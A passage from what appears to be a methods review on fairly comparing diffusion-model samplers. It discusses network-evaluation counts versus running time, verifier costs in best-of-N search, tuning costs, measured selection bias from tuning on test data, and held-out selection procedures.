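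They also tested the strategies on 100 programming problems. At 256 nominal steps, "none" solved 28.3% and high entropy 31.7%. When both used 437 passes, "none" solved 32.0%, though it is again unclear how "none" could use so many. The choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 4.7 points, so these results don't establish which strategy is better. The pass count is the paper's firmest finding because it follows from how the strategies work.

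The actual number of network evaluations (NFE) can also be lower than the nominal number. A sampler that fills every position where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold may finish an easy text in a few passes but need many for a hard one. Researchers can then match only the average NFE, which they learn after running the sampler.

### Equal passes and equal time

NFE also doesn't count the work a sampler does between network calls. Gourevitch and colleagues timed two versions of their ERF sampler for uniform diffusion. ERF starts by giving every possible token at every position a random countdown, and a token appears when its countdown reaches zero. Between network calls, the sampler must calculate when this will happen. The standard version finds each time by repeatedly halving an interval, and it changes each position about seven times. The "net-flux" version skips changes that would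 cancel one another, which leaves about one per position, and calculates its time directly with a formula.

At 8 NFE on the school mathematics task, the standard version takes 0.368 seconds per sequence and the net-flux version takes 0.130. For web text, the times are 0.647 and 0.323 seconds. Both versions call the same network eight times, so on the mathematics task those calls take at most 0.130 seconds, and at least 65% of the standard version's time goes on other work. If the net-flux version's running time grows in proportion to its calls, it could make about 22 calls in the time the standard version needs for eight.

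Those networks have about 170 million parameters. Gourevitch and colleagues also ran the samplers on DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters, about four billion of them active at a time. At 48 NFE, the standard version took 61.1 seconds per question, the net-flux version 60.4 and the usual sampler 59.4. Each pass takes so long on this model that the work between passes hardly affects the total time. A speed difference measured on a small research model may therefore disappear on a large one.

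Jiao and colleagues found that NFE was a practical stand-in for running time for image samplers. They timed six samplers on small ImageNet images and divided each sampler's time per pass by DDIM's time per pass at 10 NFE. The ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.05 at 10 NFE and from 1.01 to 1.09 at 8 NFE.

At 4 NFE, however, the samplers' times per pass ranged from 1.13 to 1.59. The slowest sampler, DPMSolver-3, took as long for four passes as the paper's F-DDIM took for six. With four passes each, their FIDs are close, at 21.50 for DPMSolver-3 and 20.55 for F-DDIM, but six passes lower F-DDIM's FID to 6.67. Some of the difference in speed may be measurement noise, since DDIM's time per pass rises from 1.12 at five passes to 1.32 at six and then falls to 1.04 at eight, for no obvious algorithmic reason.

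Shah and colleagues prefer NFE, the count of network passes, because running time also depends on the hardware, software and batch size. But NFE is a poor guide to speed when samplers do very different amounts of work outside the network, so a careful paper reports both, with all times measured on one machine. Researchers who match running time also have to enforce the time limit, which some comparisons of automated machine learning fail to do.

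### Search during sampling

The count of network evaluations can be badly incomplete when a sampler generates several candidates and keeps the best. *Scaling Inference Time Compute for Diffusion Models* (Ma et al., 2025) treats image generation as a search for good starting noise, guided by a verifier, a second model that scores the images. In the simplest version, best-of-N, the sampler finishes N images from different seeds and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Other methods also run the verifier on half-finished images to abandon bad ones early.

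Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, point out that NFE usually includes only the image model's passes. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that an image takes 50 passes and one verifier call takes as long as five. Best-of-N calls the verifier once per image, and a guided search calls it ten times:

| | Best-of-N | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Image passes | 50 | 50 |
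| Verifier time, in passes | 5 | 50 |
| Images at 4,000 NFE | 80 | 80 |
| Time for those images, in passes | 4,400 | 8,000 |
| Images in the time of 4,400 passes | 80 | 44 |

Rawal and colleagues observed this reversal with the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. At equal NFE, breadth-first search, which checks several unfinished images and continues the promising ones, was slightly ahead of best-of-N at large budgets, but best-of-N was ahead at equal time.

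They then gave each method 300 seconds per prompt on the same type of graphics processor and averaged its score over the whole period. Best-of-N beat all three guided searches, including one by Ma and colleagues, in all nine combinations of three image models and three benchmarks. On one benchmark with the smallest model, best-of-N averaged 0.65 and breadth-first search averaged 0.50. The size of such gaps depends on the verifier, and a faster one would slow the guided searches less and could change the order again.

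Rawal and colleagues' own method, Flash-BoN, makes many quick drafts, uses the verifier to choose one, and finishes only that one at full quality. To save time on the drafts, it stops early, skips some layers of the network, and estimates the output of other layers from earlier steps. Because many of its passes run only part of the network, it is easier to compare with other methods by running time than by NFE. In equal time, it scored between 0.01 and 0.08 higher than best-of-N in the nine combinations.

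Searching with a verifier also brings selection bias into the sampler. If the same model chooses the image and supplies the reported score, its errors tend to inflate the chosen image's score, just as noise tends to inflate the score of the best setting in a sweep. Flash-BoN improved the ImageReward score by 270% when ImageReward, a scoring model, also chose the images. The improvements were 6–14% across the metrics when general vision-language models were the verifiers. Bias doesn't account for all of the 270%, because the ImageReward score without search was low, which makes percentage gains look large. Rawal and colleagues use different models for choosing and scoring in their main comparison.

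*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of matched computation. Its method generates several versions of a text in parallel and weights each by the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the tokens filled so far. When the weights become very unequal, the sampler duplicates versions with high weights and drops those with low weights. At the end it returns the version with the highest weight. The weights come from passes that the sampler makes anyway, so there is no separate verifier whose evaluations must also be counted.

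With four versions, the method uses about four times as many passes as ordinary sampling. Luo and colleagues therefore also gave two rival methods about 4,000 passes per text. They didn't tune any of the methods separately:

| Method | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, without the extra passes | 46.8 | 5.33 |
| Best-of-N | 38.6 | 5.31 |
| ReMDM, a remasking sampler | 35.5 | 5.35 |
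| Self-rewarding method | 25.8 | 5.15 |

Best-of-N lowers perplexity by 8.2 points, so extra computation alone helps. The new method lowers it by 21.0 points with the same number of passes, so it uses them better by this measure.

But its entropy is also the lowest, and lower entropy by itself lowers perplexity. If the reported entropy were exactly the $H$ in Pynadath and colleagues' formula, reducing ReMDM's entropy by 0.20 would lower its perplexity to about 29. The new method would then lead by about 3 points instead of 10. A temperature sweep for each method, as Pynadath and colleagues recommend, would give a better comparison.

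In the same paper's main results for mathematics and programming, the new method runs four versions and the baseline runs one. For the language model Dream-7B, average accuracy rises from 51.9% to 56.4%. These results show that the extra computation helps, but they don't rule out that a simpler method could use it equally well.

### The cost of tuning

Matching NFE equalises the cost of producing one sample. It doesn't equalise the number of settings that each method tried or the data used to choose among them, so a score can be too high because of selection even if every pass is counted correctly. The passes used for tuning are easy to calculate:

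$$\text{tuning cost} = \text{settings} \times \text{items} \times \text{NFE}.$$

The GSM8K curves of Gourevitch and colleagues have points at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 NFE, which add up to 126 passes per question. With 1,024 questions and one answer to each, the curves for masked diffusion required this much computation:

| Curve | Candidates | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| One setting fixed in advance | 1 | 129,024 |
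| A rival method | 16 | 2.1 million |
| ERC | 64 | 8.3 million |

At each point in the figure, ERC and the other methods use the same number of network function evaluations (NFE), but ERC used four times as many passes to choose its setting.

Counting these passes would not fully solve the problem, because selection bias depends on how many settings could plausibly have scored best and how noisy their scores were, not on how much computation the search used. The passes needed to try 16 settings at 64 NFE would be enough to try 128 at 8 NFE. If researchers gave every cell of a table the same total computation for tuning, the fast samplers would get more tries and larger biases. An equal number of tries, as in the min-p dispute, avoids this imbalance but gives the slow samplers more computation.

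Flash-BoN also requires computation that isn't counted. It does worse than best-of-N if the combination of shortcuts used for its drafts is chosen at random. Rawal and colleagues searched for a good combination with 200 rounds of optimisation on 120 prompts, once per image model. If every round made one draft per prompt, each search required 24,000 drafts, none of which count towards the 300 seconds. This extra computation is negligible for a company that generates millions of images, but not for someone who wants a few hundred.

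The search gives Flash-BoN little or no selection bias, though, because the 120 prompts were separate from the test prompts and the search optimized for speed and similarity to full-quality images rather than benchmark score.

### One budget or the whole curve

A table at a single NFE shows only one point on each sampler's curve of quality against computation. As the CIFAR-10 results of Jiao and colleagues showed, the samplers' ranking can change at another NFE. UniPC-3's FID drops from 50.09 at 6 NFE to 6.54 at 8, so it would look useless in a paper that reported only 6 NFE, but like the best of their five deterministic samplers in one that reported only 10.

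A curve can also show how much computation a sampler saves. On larger ImageNet pictures, F-DDIM reaches an FID of 5.04 with eight passes, while DDIM reaches only 5.98 with 20. F-DDIM therefore needs less than half as many passes to match DDIM's quality. Its advantage over UniPC-3 is much smaller, and at 20 passes both have an FID of 2.11.

Full curves also help when a paper compares unequal budgets. Jiao and colleagues clearly state that they give their stochastic sampler, F-DDPM, 1.5 times as many passes as the deterministic samplers in the same table row. On CIFAR-10, F-DDPM with nine passes has an FID of 8.63, better than F-DDIM's 9.47 with six. But F-DDIM reaches 4.9 with only eight passes, so the deterministic sampler is clearly better at about equal numbers of passes, even though its FID is worse in that row.

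Choosing which budget to report is also a form of selection. Suppose two samplers are equally good and a researcher compares them at six budgets with independent noise. The new sampler will be ahead at one or more budgets 98% of the time. If each gap has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the new sampler's largest lead is about 0.9 points on average. A researcher who reports only that budget in the abstract will usually have an improvement to show, even with one fixed setting per sampler and the same NFE for both.

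## How large the distortion is when measured

The selection biases calculated so far depend on assumptions about how noisy the scores are and how many settings could have been selected. Researchers can also measure the bias by choosing a setting once on the test data and once on separate data, and comparing the test scores of the two choices. The experiments below do this in other areas of machine learning, but none involves samplers.

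Early evidence suggested that heavy use of a test set does little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, but the models kept almost the same order, so years of tuning on the old images probably did not cause the drop. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). They found little overfitting, typically less than a point of accuracy, except where test sets were very small or unrepresentative.

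### 36,000 trained models

Fregonara and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with eight models on each of five benchmarks. Two benchmarks are CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small artificial version of digit recognition. The other three come from GLUE and ask whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each model on each benchmark, they repeated this procedure 30 times:

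1. Draw a training set at random from all the labelled examples, and split the unused examples into equal validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random settings of the learning rate, weight decay and other training hyperparameters, including the random seed.
3. Train the model with each setting and score it on both sets.
4. Compare the test score of the setting that did best on the validation set with that of the setting that did best on the test set.

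This took 36,000 trained models and about 8,000 hours on graphics processors.

In any one run, the test-tuned score is at least as high as the validation-tuned score, because the test-tuned setting is the one with the highest test score. The average difference between the two equals the selection bias. Both sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so a setting chosen on one half is on average just as good as a setting chosen on the other, and the difference in their reported scores is luck. All the figures in this table except the number of items are in percentage points:

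| Benchmark | Test items | Average bias | Range over the eight models | Run-to-run variation | Bias with tied settings and independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.34 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 2.18 | 3.7 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 2.26 | 4.2 |

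The last column multiplies the standard error of one score by 2.04, the expected maximum for 30 settings. The measured bias is a quarter to a half of that, as expected when the settings share test items and are not equally good. On CIFAR-10, both rules picked the same setting in nearly half of the runs, and selecting on the test data gained nothing in those runs. On MRPC, they agreed in about 12% of the runs.

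A test on new images shows that the CIFAR-10 bias was luck. Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images collected by Recht and colleagues. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the test-tuned models had lost the 0.12-point advantage they had on the original test images. Picking the models that did best on CIFAR-10.1 itself raised the average to 86.55%, 0.39 points above the validation-tuned models. This bias is about three times as large as on the original test images because the new set is smaller and the models are less accurate on it. Together these differences raise the standard error of a score from 0.23 to 0.77 points, which is enough by itself to produce a bias of about 0.4 points.

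Fregonara and colleagues compare the bias with run-to-run variation, which is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score when everything, including the data split, changes. The bias is smaller than this variation in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and they conclude that it is comparable to natural variability. That is a fair description for someone reading a single result, but averaging over more runs reduces the effect of run-to-run variation without reducing the bias. On RTE, the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, while the bias is still 1.8 points.

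The experiment also shows that overfitting from choosing settings on test data is limited. Models trained on the test items scored almost 100% on all five benchmarks. Choosing the best of 30 settings on those items raised scores by at most a tenth of the gap between the score without this selection and the score of the models trained on the test items.

The authors note that they drew settings at random, without using earlier results to decide what to try next. A researcher who adjusts the settings after looking at each score, or an optimiser that does so automatically, could overfit more. The experiments covered only image and text classification. The authors also write that they don't want to make tuning on test data normal.

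### Whether rankings survive

The same experiment gives the best available evidence on whether test-tuning changes which model looks better. Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight models on each benchmark by their average honest score and counted how many overtook a better model under different rules:

| Benchmark | Only the climbing model test-tuned | All models test-tuned | No test-tuning, different sample of runs |
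|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| RTE | 5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| MRPC | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total of 40 | 18 | 2 | 2.7 |

Choosing settings on the test data distorts a comparison most when it is done for only one model. On RTE, for example, the language model BERT scores 67.9% and ranks fifth when its settings are chosen on validation data. Choosing them on the test data raises its score to 69.6%, which would put it ahead of two better models whose settings were chosen on validation data. But no model climbed more than two places this way.

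When every model was tuned on test data, only two overtook a better one, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark. The last column shows how many models change places on average when all of them are tuned on validation data and only the sample of runs changes. Tuning every model on test data therefore changed the averaged rankings no more than repeating the validation-tuned study with a new sample of runs would.

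Both swaps in rank were between models with similar scores. On CoLA, XLNet leads DistilBERT by 0.14 points when settings are chosen without the test data, but trails by 0.36 when they are chosen on it. Choosing on test data inflated XLNet's score by only 0.20 points and DistilBERT's by 0.69, even though both models had 30 settings from the same ranges. On MRPC, a lead of 0.30 points became a deficit of 0.03. Outside CIFAR-10, where the biases are tiny, nine pairs of models adjacent in the ranking were less than half a point apart, and two of those pairs swapped. The low total of 2 swaps in 40 is therefore partly due to how far apart most of the models were.

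These rankings also use averages over 30 runs, more than most papers have. Within a single run, tuning all eight models on test data reversed the order of an average of between 1.0 (CIFAR-10) and 3.6 (MRPC) of the 28 pairs. Two runs without test-tuning disagreed with each other on at least twice as many pairs. Both effects are therefore a concern in a table based on one run, but chance variation between runs is the larger one.

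Tuning on test data also made the differences between models look slightly smaller on four of the five benchmarks, because weaker models tended to gain more. On RTE, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 14.6 points to 13.0. Selecting on test data can therefore understate a real advantage even when the same selection rule is used for every model and their ranking doesn't change.

### An audit of an automated search

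In the second controlled study, only one side was tuned on test data, and computing time was also unequal. Zhang and Zhao had compared their search program, Orcetra, with two established search programs, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. In the direct comparison between Orcetra and FLAML, the probability of a record this lopsided arising by chance was about $10^{-45}$.

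That tiny probability does not rule out selection bias, because the test behind it measures only whether one program wins more often than the other. A bias that favours the same program on every dataset also makes it win more often. The bias favoured Orcetra because only its score was the best of many on the test data.

Orcetra also ran past its time limit. It checked the time only before starting a new model, so a slow model that began in the 59th second ran to the end. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao had made this worse by running four datasets at once on one machine, with every program requesting all the processor cores. Under that load, the other programs mostly kept to the limit and tried fewer models, while Orcetra kept trying models and took longer.

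For the corrected comparison, Zhang and Zhao made Orcetra choose its model on a validation set, stopped it from outside when time ran out, and gave every program the same number of cores. Orcetra still ran slightly over, with a median of 72 seconds. These are the percentages of 143 datasets on which each program had the best score:

| Comparison | Orcetra | FLAML | AutoGluon | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
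| Original | 59.4 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Corrected | 34.3 | 28.0 | 27.3 | 10.5 |

In direct comparisons Orcetra now beat FLAML by 73 datasets to 62 and AutoGluon by 68 to 62, and neither result is statistically significant.

To find out how much of the fall came from the selection rule, Zhang and Zhao scored a single set of searches in three ways on 104 datasets. The rivals' scores stayed the same throughout:

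| How Orcetra's score came about | Datasets won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest test score of any model tried | 39 | 37.5% |
| Test score of the model that did best on validation data | 34 | 32.7% |
| The same model, retrained with the validation data added | 42 | 40.4% |

The first two rows use the same trained models, so the 4.8-point difference between them is the effect of the selection rule. That difference amounts to only five datasets, so it is rather uncertain. Orcetra then won eight more datasets after retraining on the additional data. Once it could use its validation data for the final training, selecting without the test data did not lower its overall result in this comparison.

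Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall of about 20 points to computing time. They get this figure by subtraction, and the corrected run also differed in other ways, such as the number of models tried. But FLAML's rise from 11.2% to 28.0% supports them, since FLAML had suffered under the overloaded machine. So does a look back at the original results. On the 174 datasets where Orcetra had taken no longer than FLAML, it won 49.4%, compared with 57.1% overall. (Those datasets were probably easier than average, so this is only a rough guide.)

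One earlier result is harder to explain. When Orcetra was compared with FLAML alone, with 30 seconds per dataset and nothing else running, the two programs took about the same median time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Unequal time can't explain much of that, and a selection effect of the size measured later seems too small to explain the rest. Orcetra may have tried more models with the whole machine available, but Zhang and Zhao didn't rerun this comparison under the corrected rules.

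The bias in the scores themselves averaged 0.27 points of accuracy on the classification datasets, about a fifth of the predicted bound. On two thirds of the datasets the bias was exactly zero, because the model that did best on validation data also had the highest test score. On the worst dataset it was 3.25 points. The average bias grew as the search went on, from 0.11 points after two models to 0.27 after 80, though few of the searches lasted that long.

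While writing the paper, Zhang and Zhao found a third defect. They had rerun the regression datasets to test a new feature in Orcetra, and its wins rose from 70 to 91 out of 131. But Orcetra's own score was identical on 117 of the datasets, and the new feature never produced the winning model. The rivals had scored worse because the machine was busier during the rerun. Merging the new results with the old ones would have raised Orcetra's overall share of wins from 57.1% to 61.2%. Comparing scores from different sessions can mislead even when nobody selects anything.

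### A test-tuned model on public leaderboards

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tested how far a single model can rise in the rankings when its developers tune it on the test data and its rivals' scores don't change. They used the 22 Therapeutics Data Commons leaderboards for models that predict how drugs behave in the body, such as how quickly the liver clears them. Anyone can download the test sets.

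Their own models, developed at the company Receptor.AI, take shape in two stages. The developers first add groups of molecular features one at a time and keep those that help, and then an optimiser searches for good hyperparameters. In the honest version both stages used only training data. For the overfitted version, Koleiev and colleagues used the test molecules instead. Some of the results (higher scores are better, with the rank in brackets):

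| Leaderboard | Honest | Test-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance in liver microsomes | 0.554 (14) | 0.631 (1) |
| Liver injury | 0.860 (16) | 0.942 (2) |
| Ames test for mutations | 0.842 (10) | 0.872 (1) |
| Oral bioavailability | 0.674 (21) | 0.715 (21) |
| Volume of distribution | 0.495 (11) | 0.491 (13) |

The models that were not overfitted reached the top three on two leaderboards, while the overfitted ones did so on ten and came first on five. A developer could therefore move a middling model to the top of several leaderboards without improving it.

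Small changes in rank in this study deserve little weight. Koleiev and colleagues report each version's best rank from three stages of development, so even the honest results involve a little selection on test data. On one leaderboard, the overfitted model has a lower score than the honest one but a better rank, which can't be right if both were ranked against the same models. The large improvements in rank don't depend on these details.

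Test data can also influence tuning by accident. The developer of two highly ranked entries had split the data again before tuning, which put some test molecules in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

Test-tuning has limits even on these leaderboards. MapLight, which uses the same molecular features for every task, ranks in the top three on 17 of the 22, while the deliberately overfitted models did so on ten. Koleiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the regular leaders owe their positions to better methods.

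### Why the conclusions differ

Fregonara and colleagues describe test-tuning as fairly benign, while Koleiev and colleagues show mediocre models jumping to first place. Differences in who tuned on which data explain most of the disagreement. In the leaderboard study, only one competitor tuned on test data, and 18 of 40 models overtook a better one under that same condition.

The larger jumps probably have other causes too. Koleiev and colleagues chose among sets of features as well as hyperparameters. Both of their stages also used earlier results to decide what to try next, which Fregonara and colleagues had named as a likely cause of larger biases. In addition, many leaderboard entries have nearly the same score, so a small improvement passes several of them at once. Narrow margins helped Orcetra in the same way.

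The distortion is larger when the test set is small. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that the language model that scores best on a random half of the tasks scores an average of 1.96 points lower on the other half.

Averages can also hide occasional serious errors in the choice of setting. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) re-analysed several large collections of tuning experiments to find searches that had dropped a setting for one with a better validation score but a worse test score. Excluding searches that had barely improved on their starting point, about 60% showed no such loss, but in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried. This rate ranged from almost zero to more than 15% across collections. Such losses are in real quality, separate from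 any inflation of the reported score, and can also happen when researchers tune on validation data.

These measurements suggest that when competing methods get the same number of settings, the same test items and the same computing time, choosing the best setting on the test data usually adds between a tenth of a point and two points to each score. It seldom changes the ranking unless the methods are nearly tied. When these conditions favor one method, the ranking often changes. Unequal computing time can matter more than the selection rule, as it apparently did for Orcetra.

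### What carries over to samplers

The mathematics of selection is the same for samplers, but the sources of noise differ. Fregonara and colleagues trained a new network for each setting. They attribute 16% to 28% of the bias to the random seed for training and the rest to the other hyperparameters. A sampler sweep uses one trained network throughout, so the training seed adds no variation between settings. Two settings that share a network should also agree on more of the test items than two separately trained networks do, which leaves less noise to bias the selected result.

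Unlike a trained classifier, which gives the same answer every time, a sampler draws its outputs at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much this matters for language models. It separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. When two models answer the same questions, most of the data noise cancels, and prediction noise is typically the larger part of what remains. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so prediction noise typically accounts for at least 80% of the variance in the difference between two models.

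Testing every temperature on the same questions therefore doesn't remove the noise that a sweep selects on. Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per question, the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score, which implies a correlation of 0.5 between the scores. In the earlier example of 16 equally good settings, that correlation would give a selection bias of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for independent scores and 0.9 for a correlation of 0.8.

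For a real sweep, 1.4 points is probably too high, because Wang compared different models rather than settings of one model, some temperatures really are better than others, and answers vary less between draws at low temperatures. Averaging two seeds, as Gourevitch and colleagues did for their Sudoku tables, would lower this to about 1 point if nearly all of the noise comes from randomness in the sampled answers. The classifier results suggest a similar size. On CoLA, whose 1,763 test items make it the benchmark closest in size to the Sudoku and GSM8K tests, the average bias was 0.6 points with 30 settings.

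A bias of around half a point matters because many differences between samplers are smaller than one point. Several leads in the Sudoku tables are under half a point, and two of nine pairs of classifiers swapped places at about that distance. Treating both samplers equally would probably remove most of the bias, but we can't tell from the classifier experiments how much would remain between two samplers.

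Orcetra ran past its time limit, and a very similar problem occurs in discrete diffusion. The remasking strategies that Shah and colleagues tested made very different numbers of passes for the same nominal number of steps.

None of these studies measured how much the lowest FID in an image sampler's sweep understates the FID of a fresh set of images from the same setting. They measured how well models predict labels or other known answers, or how well they complete tasks. The bias in FID depends on how much FID varies between sets of generated images, so the percentages from the classifier experiments don't apply to it.

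## Choosing settings on held-out data

A researcher can avoid selection bias by choosing each sampler's setting on one set of items and reporting its score on another. However, the reported score is less precise, and the chosen setting may be slightly worse.

### The basic procedure

For a benchmark with right and wrong answers, the researcher should:

1. split the items at random into a selection part and a reporting part, using the same split for every sampler,
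2. run every sampler's full sweep on the selection part,
3. choose and freeze one setting per sampler, or one per sampler at each budget,
4. run only the frozen settings on the reporting part, with new seeds, and
5. report those scores.

The reporting items work only once. A researcher who sees a disappointing score on them, changes the grid and tries again is now using them for selection. The split also fails if near-copies of one puzzle end up on both sides, so they should all go on the same side.

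With this procedure, choosing a separate setting for every cell no longer inflates the scores.

The earlier example had 16 settings, 2,000 puzzles, a solve rate near 40%, a correlation of 0.8 between settings and a true spread of 1 point. Scoring on 1,500 puzzles instead of 2,000 raises the standard error from 1.10 to 1.26 points. Choosing on 500 puzzles doubles each setting's own noise, from 0.49 to 0.98 points, so the researcher picks the wrong setting more often. The table shows several splits. The shortfall is how far, on average, the chosen setting's true quality falls below that of the best of the 16.

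| Items for selection | Items for reporting | Standard error | Shortfall | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 1.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 2.19 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2,000 | the same 2,000 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Splitting the puzzles 500 to 1,500 therefore lowers the chosen setting's real quality by about 0.3 points compared with choosing on all the puzzles, and it removes a bias of about 0.4 points.

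Choosing settings on held-out data also takes less computation. Sweeping 16 settings on 500 puzzles and scoring the chosen one on the other 1,500 takes 9,500 answers, while sweeping all 16 on all 2,000 puzzles takes 32,000. The researcher can use some of the difference to run extra seeds. If randomness in the answers causes 80% of each setting's own noise, in line with what Wang found for pairs of models, running three seeds per setting on the 500 selection puzzles lowers the shortfall from 0.50 to 0.30 points. This brings the total to 25,500 answers, still fewer than the full sweep.

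### Why the shortfall belongs in the score

It is fair to judge a sampler by a setting chosen on held-out data, even if that setting isn't its best, because users don't know the best setting either. They tune on whatever examples they have, sometimes choose badly, and then run the sampler on new inputs.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define the quantity to estimate accordingly. Let $D$ be the items used for tuning, $B$ the tuning budget, and $\hat a(B;D)$ the setting that the tuning returns. Then

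$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}}, \hat a(B;D))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score of that setting on a new item $W^{\text{new}}$. The average runs over new items, and also over the tuning items and any randomness in the tuning. It therefore includes the occasions when tuning goes wrong.

This can change which sampler looks better. Suppose sampler A solves 50% of puzzles at all 16 settings, while sampler B solves 51% at one setting and 49.5% at the other 15. With 500 selection puzzles and the same correlation as before, the researcher finds B's best setting only about 42% of the time. B's expected score after tuning is then 50.1%, barely above A's, although B's best setting is one point better. Someone with 50,000 selection puzzles would nearly always find that setting and should prefer B. A held-out score therefore depends on the size of the selection part, so the paper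 should state that size.

After the comparison, the researcher can choose again using all 2,000 puzzles before recommending a setting to users. The published score then slightly understates, on average, how well the recommended setting performs.

### A held-out sweep in practice

A recent sampler for masked diffusion language models shows how choosing settings on held-out data works under real constraints. *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Oved and Wolf, 2026) describes a method that aims to fill many positions at once without producing inconsistent tokens. The method measures how much filling one position would change the network's confidence at another. It has three settings: the threshold for filling a position, the number of these measurements per step, and whether the measurements run in a separate call to the network.

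Oved and Wolf scored their candidate settings on the first 100 training questions of GSM8K. They chose the most accurate candidate, breaking ties in favor of the one that needed fewer steps. For the LLaDA models, this gave a threshold of 0.9 with 12 measurements per step. The candidates scored between 84% and 91%, and a score in that range on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the choice was very noisy. On 90 validation problems from MBPP, a programming benchmark, a threshold of 0.95 was ahead by two problems.

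A noisy choice of setting can lower the new method's accuracy, but it can't inflate its test score. On the 1,319 test questions, LLaDA-8B got 76.3% with the chosen setting and 76.6% with mean-field decoding, the method that Oved and Wolf build on. The new method needed 40 network passes per answer instead of 65. Luck on 100 training questions could hardly explain a reduction that large.

The drop from at least 84% on the selection questions to 76.3% on the test questions seems too large to be due to selection luck alone. The 100 selection questions may have been easy, or the network may have learned from the public training questions. The second possibility is a risk of selecting on training data, because the best setting for questions a network has seen may not be the best for new ones.

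Oved and Wolf disclose that they ran other variants of their method on the test sets during development, and that they extended the list of candidates once and then applied the same rule again. The rule does not cover either step, so what they learned from the test sets may have influenced which candidates made the list. The competing methods kept their published settings, so only the new method had its settings chosen for this comparison. This is less worrying given a sweep of every method's threshold, in which the new method reaches a given accuracy in fewer steps than mean-field decoding over most of the range on three of the four benchmarks.

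### Fresh seeds and fresh items

Some researchers rerun the winning setting with new seeds on the same test items. This is cheap, but it removes only part of the bias:

| Check on the winning setting | Removes luck with seeds | Removes luck with items | Tests transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same items | Yes | No | No |
| New items from the same benchmark | Yes | Yes | No |
| A different benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |

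In the example with 16 equally good settings, the winner's score was 0.87 points too high. If seeds cause 80% of each setting's own noise, rerunning the winner with new seeds removes about 0.70 points of this bias and leaves 0.17. Rerunning the winners is therefore well worth the effort for a table already tuned on the test data. Only the new scores should appear in the table, since averaging them with the old ones would bring part of the bias back.

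The remaining 0.17 points come from settings that happen to suit these puzzles. Wang points out that a researcher can measure noise from seeds directly by drawing new answers, but can't measure noise from the choice of questions that way, because the benchmark is a single fixed sample.

All the methods in Oved and Wolf's experiments are deterministic because they always choose the most likely token, so rerunning them with new seeds should give the same answers. The luck in their scores comes entirely from which items were used, so only testing on new items can remove it.

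Evaluating on a different benchmark also tests whether a setting suits other tasks. Oved and Wolf chose their settings on school mathematics and used them for programming too. Compared with mean-field decoding, their method lost the most accuracy on programming benchmarks, including 6.1 points for the model Dream on HumanEval. Poor transfer might explain these losses, but the separate check on programming problems had picked the same setting for Dream, and HumanEval has only 164 problems. To isolate transfer, a researcher would have to run several settings on the new benchmark and see whether the original choice still does well among them.

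### What a split means for FID

For FID, which doesn't use correct answers, a researcher can hold out the seeds, the prompts or class labels, and the real reference images.

The simplest option is to hold out seeds. The researcher runs the sweep with one set of seeds, then generates 50,000 images from new seeds with the chosen setting and reports their FID. This is better than splitting one set of 50,000 images between selection and reporting, because FID rises when it is computed from fewer images.

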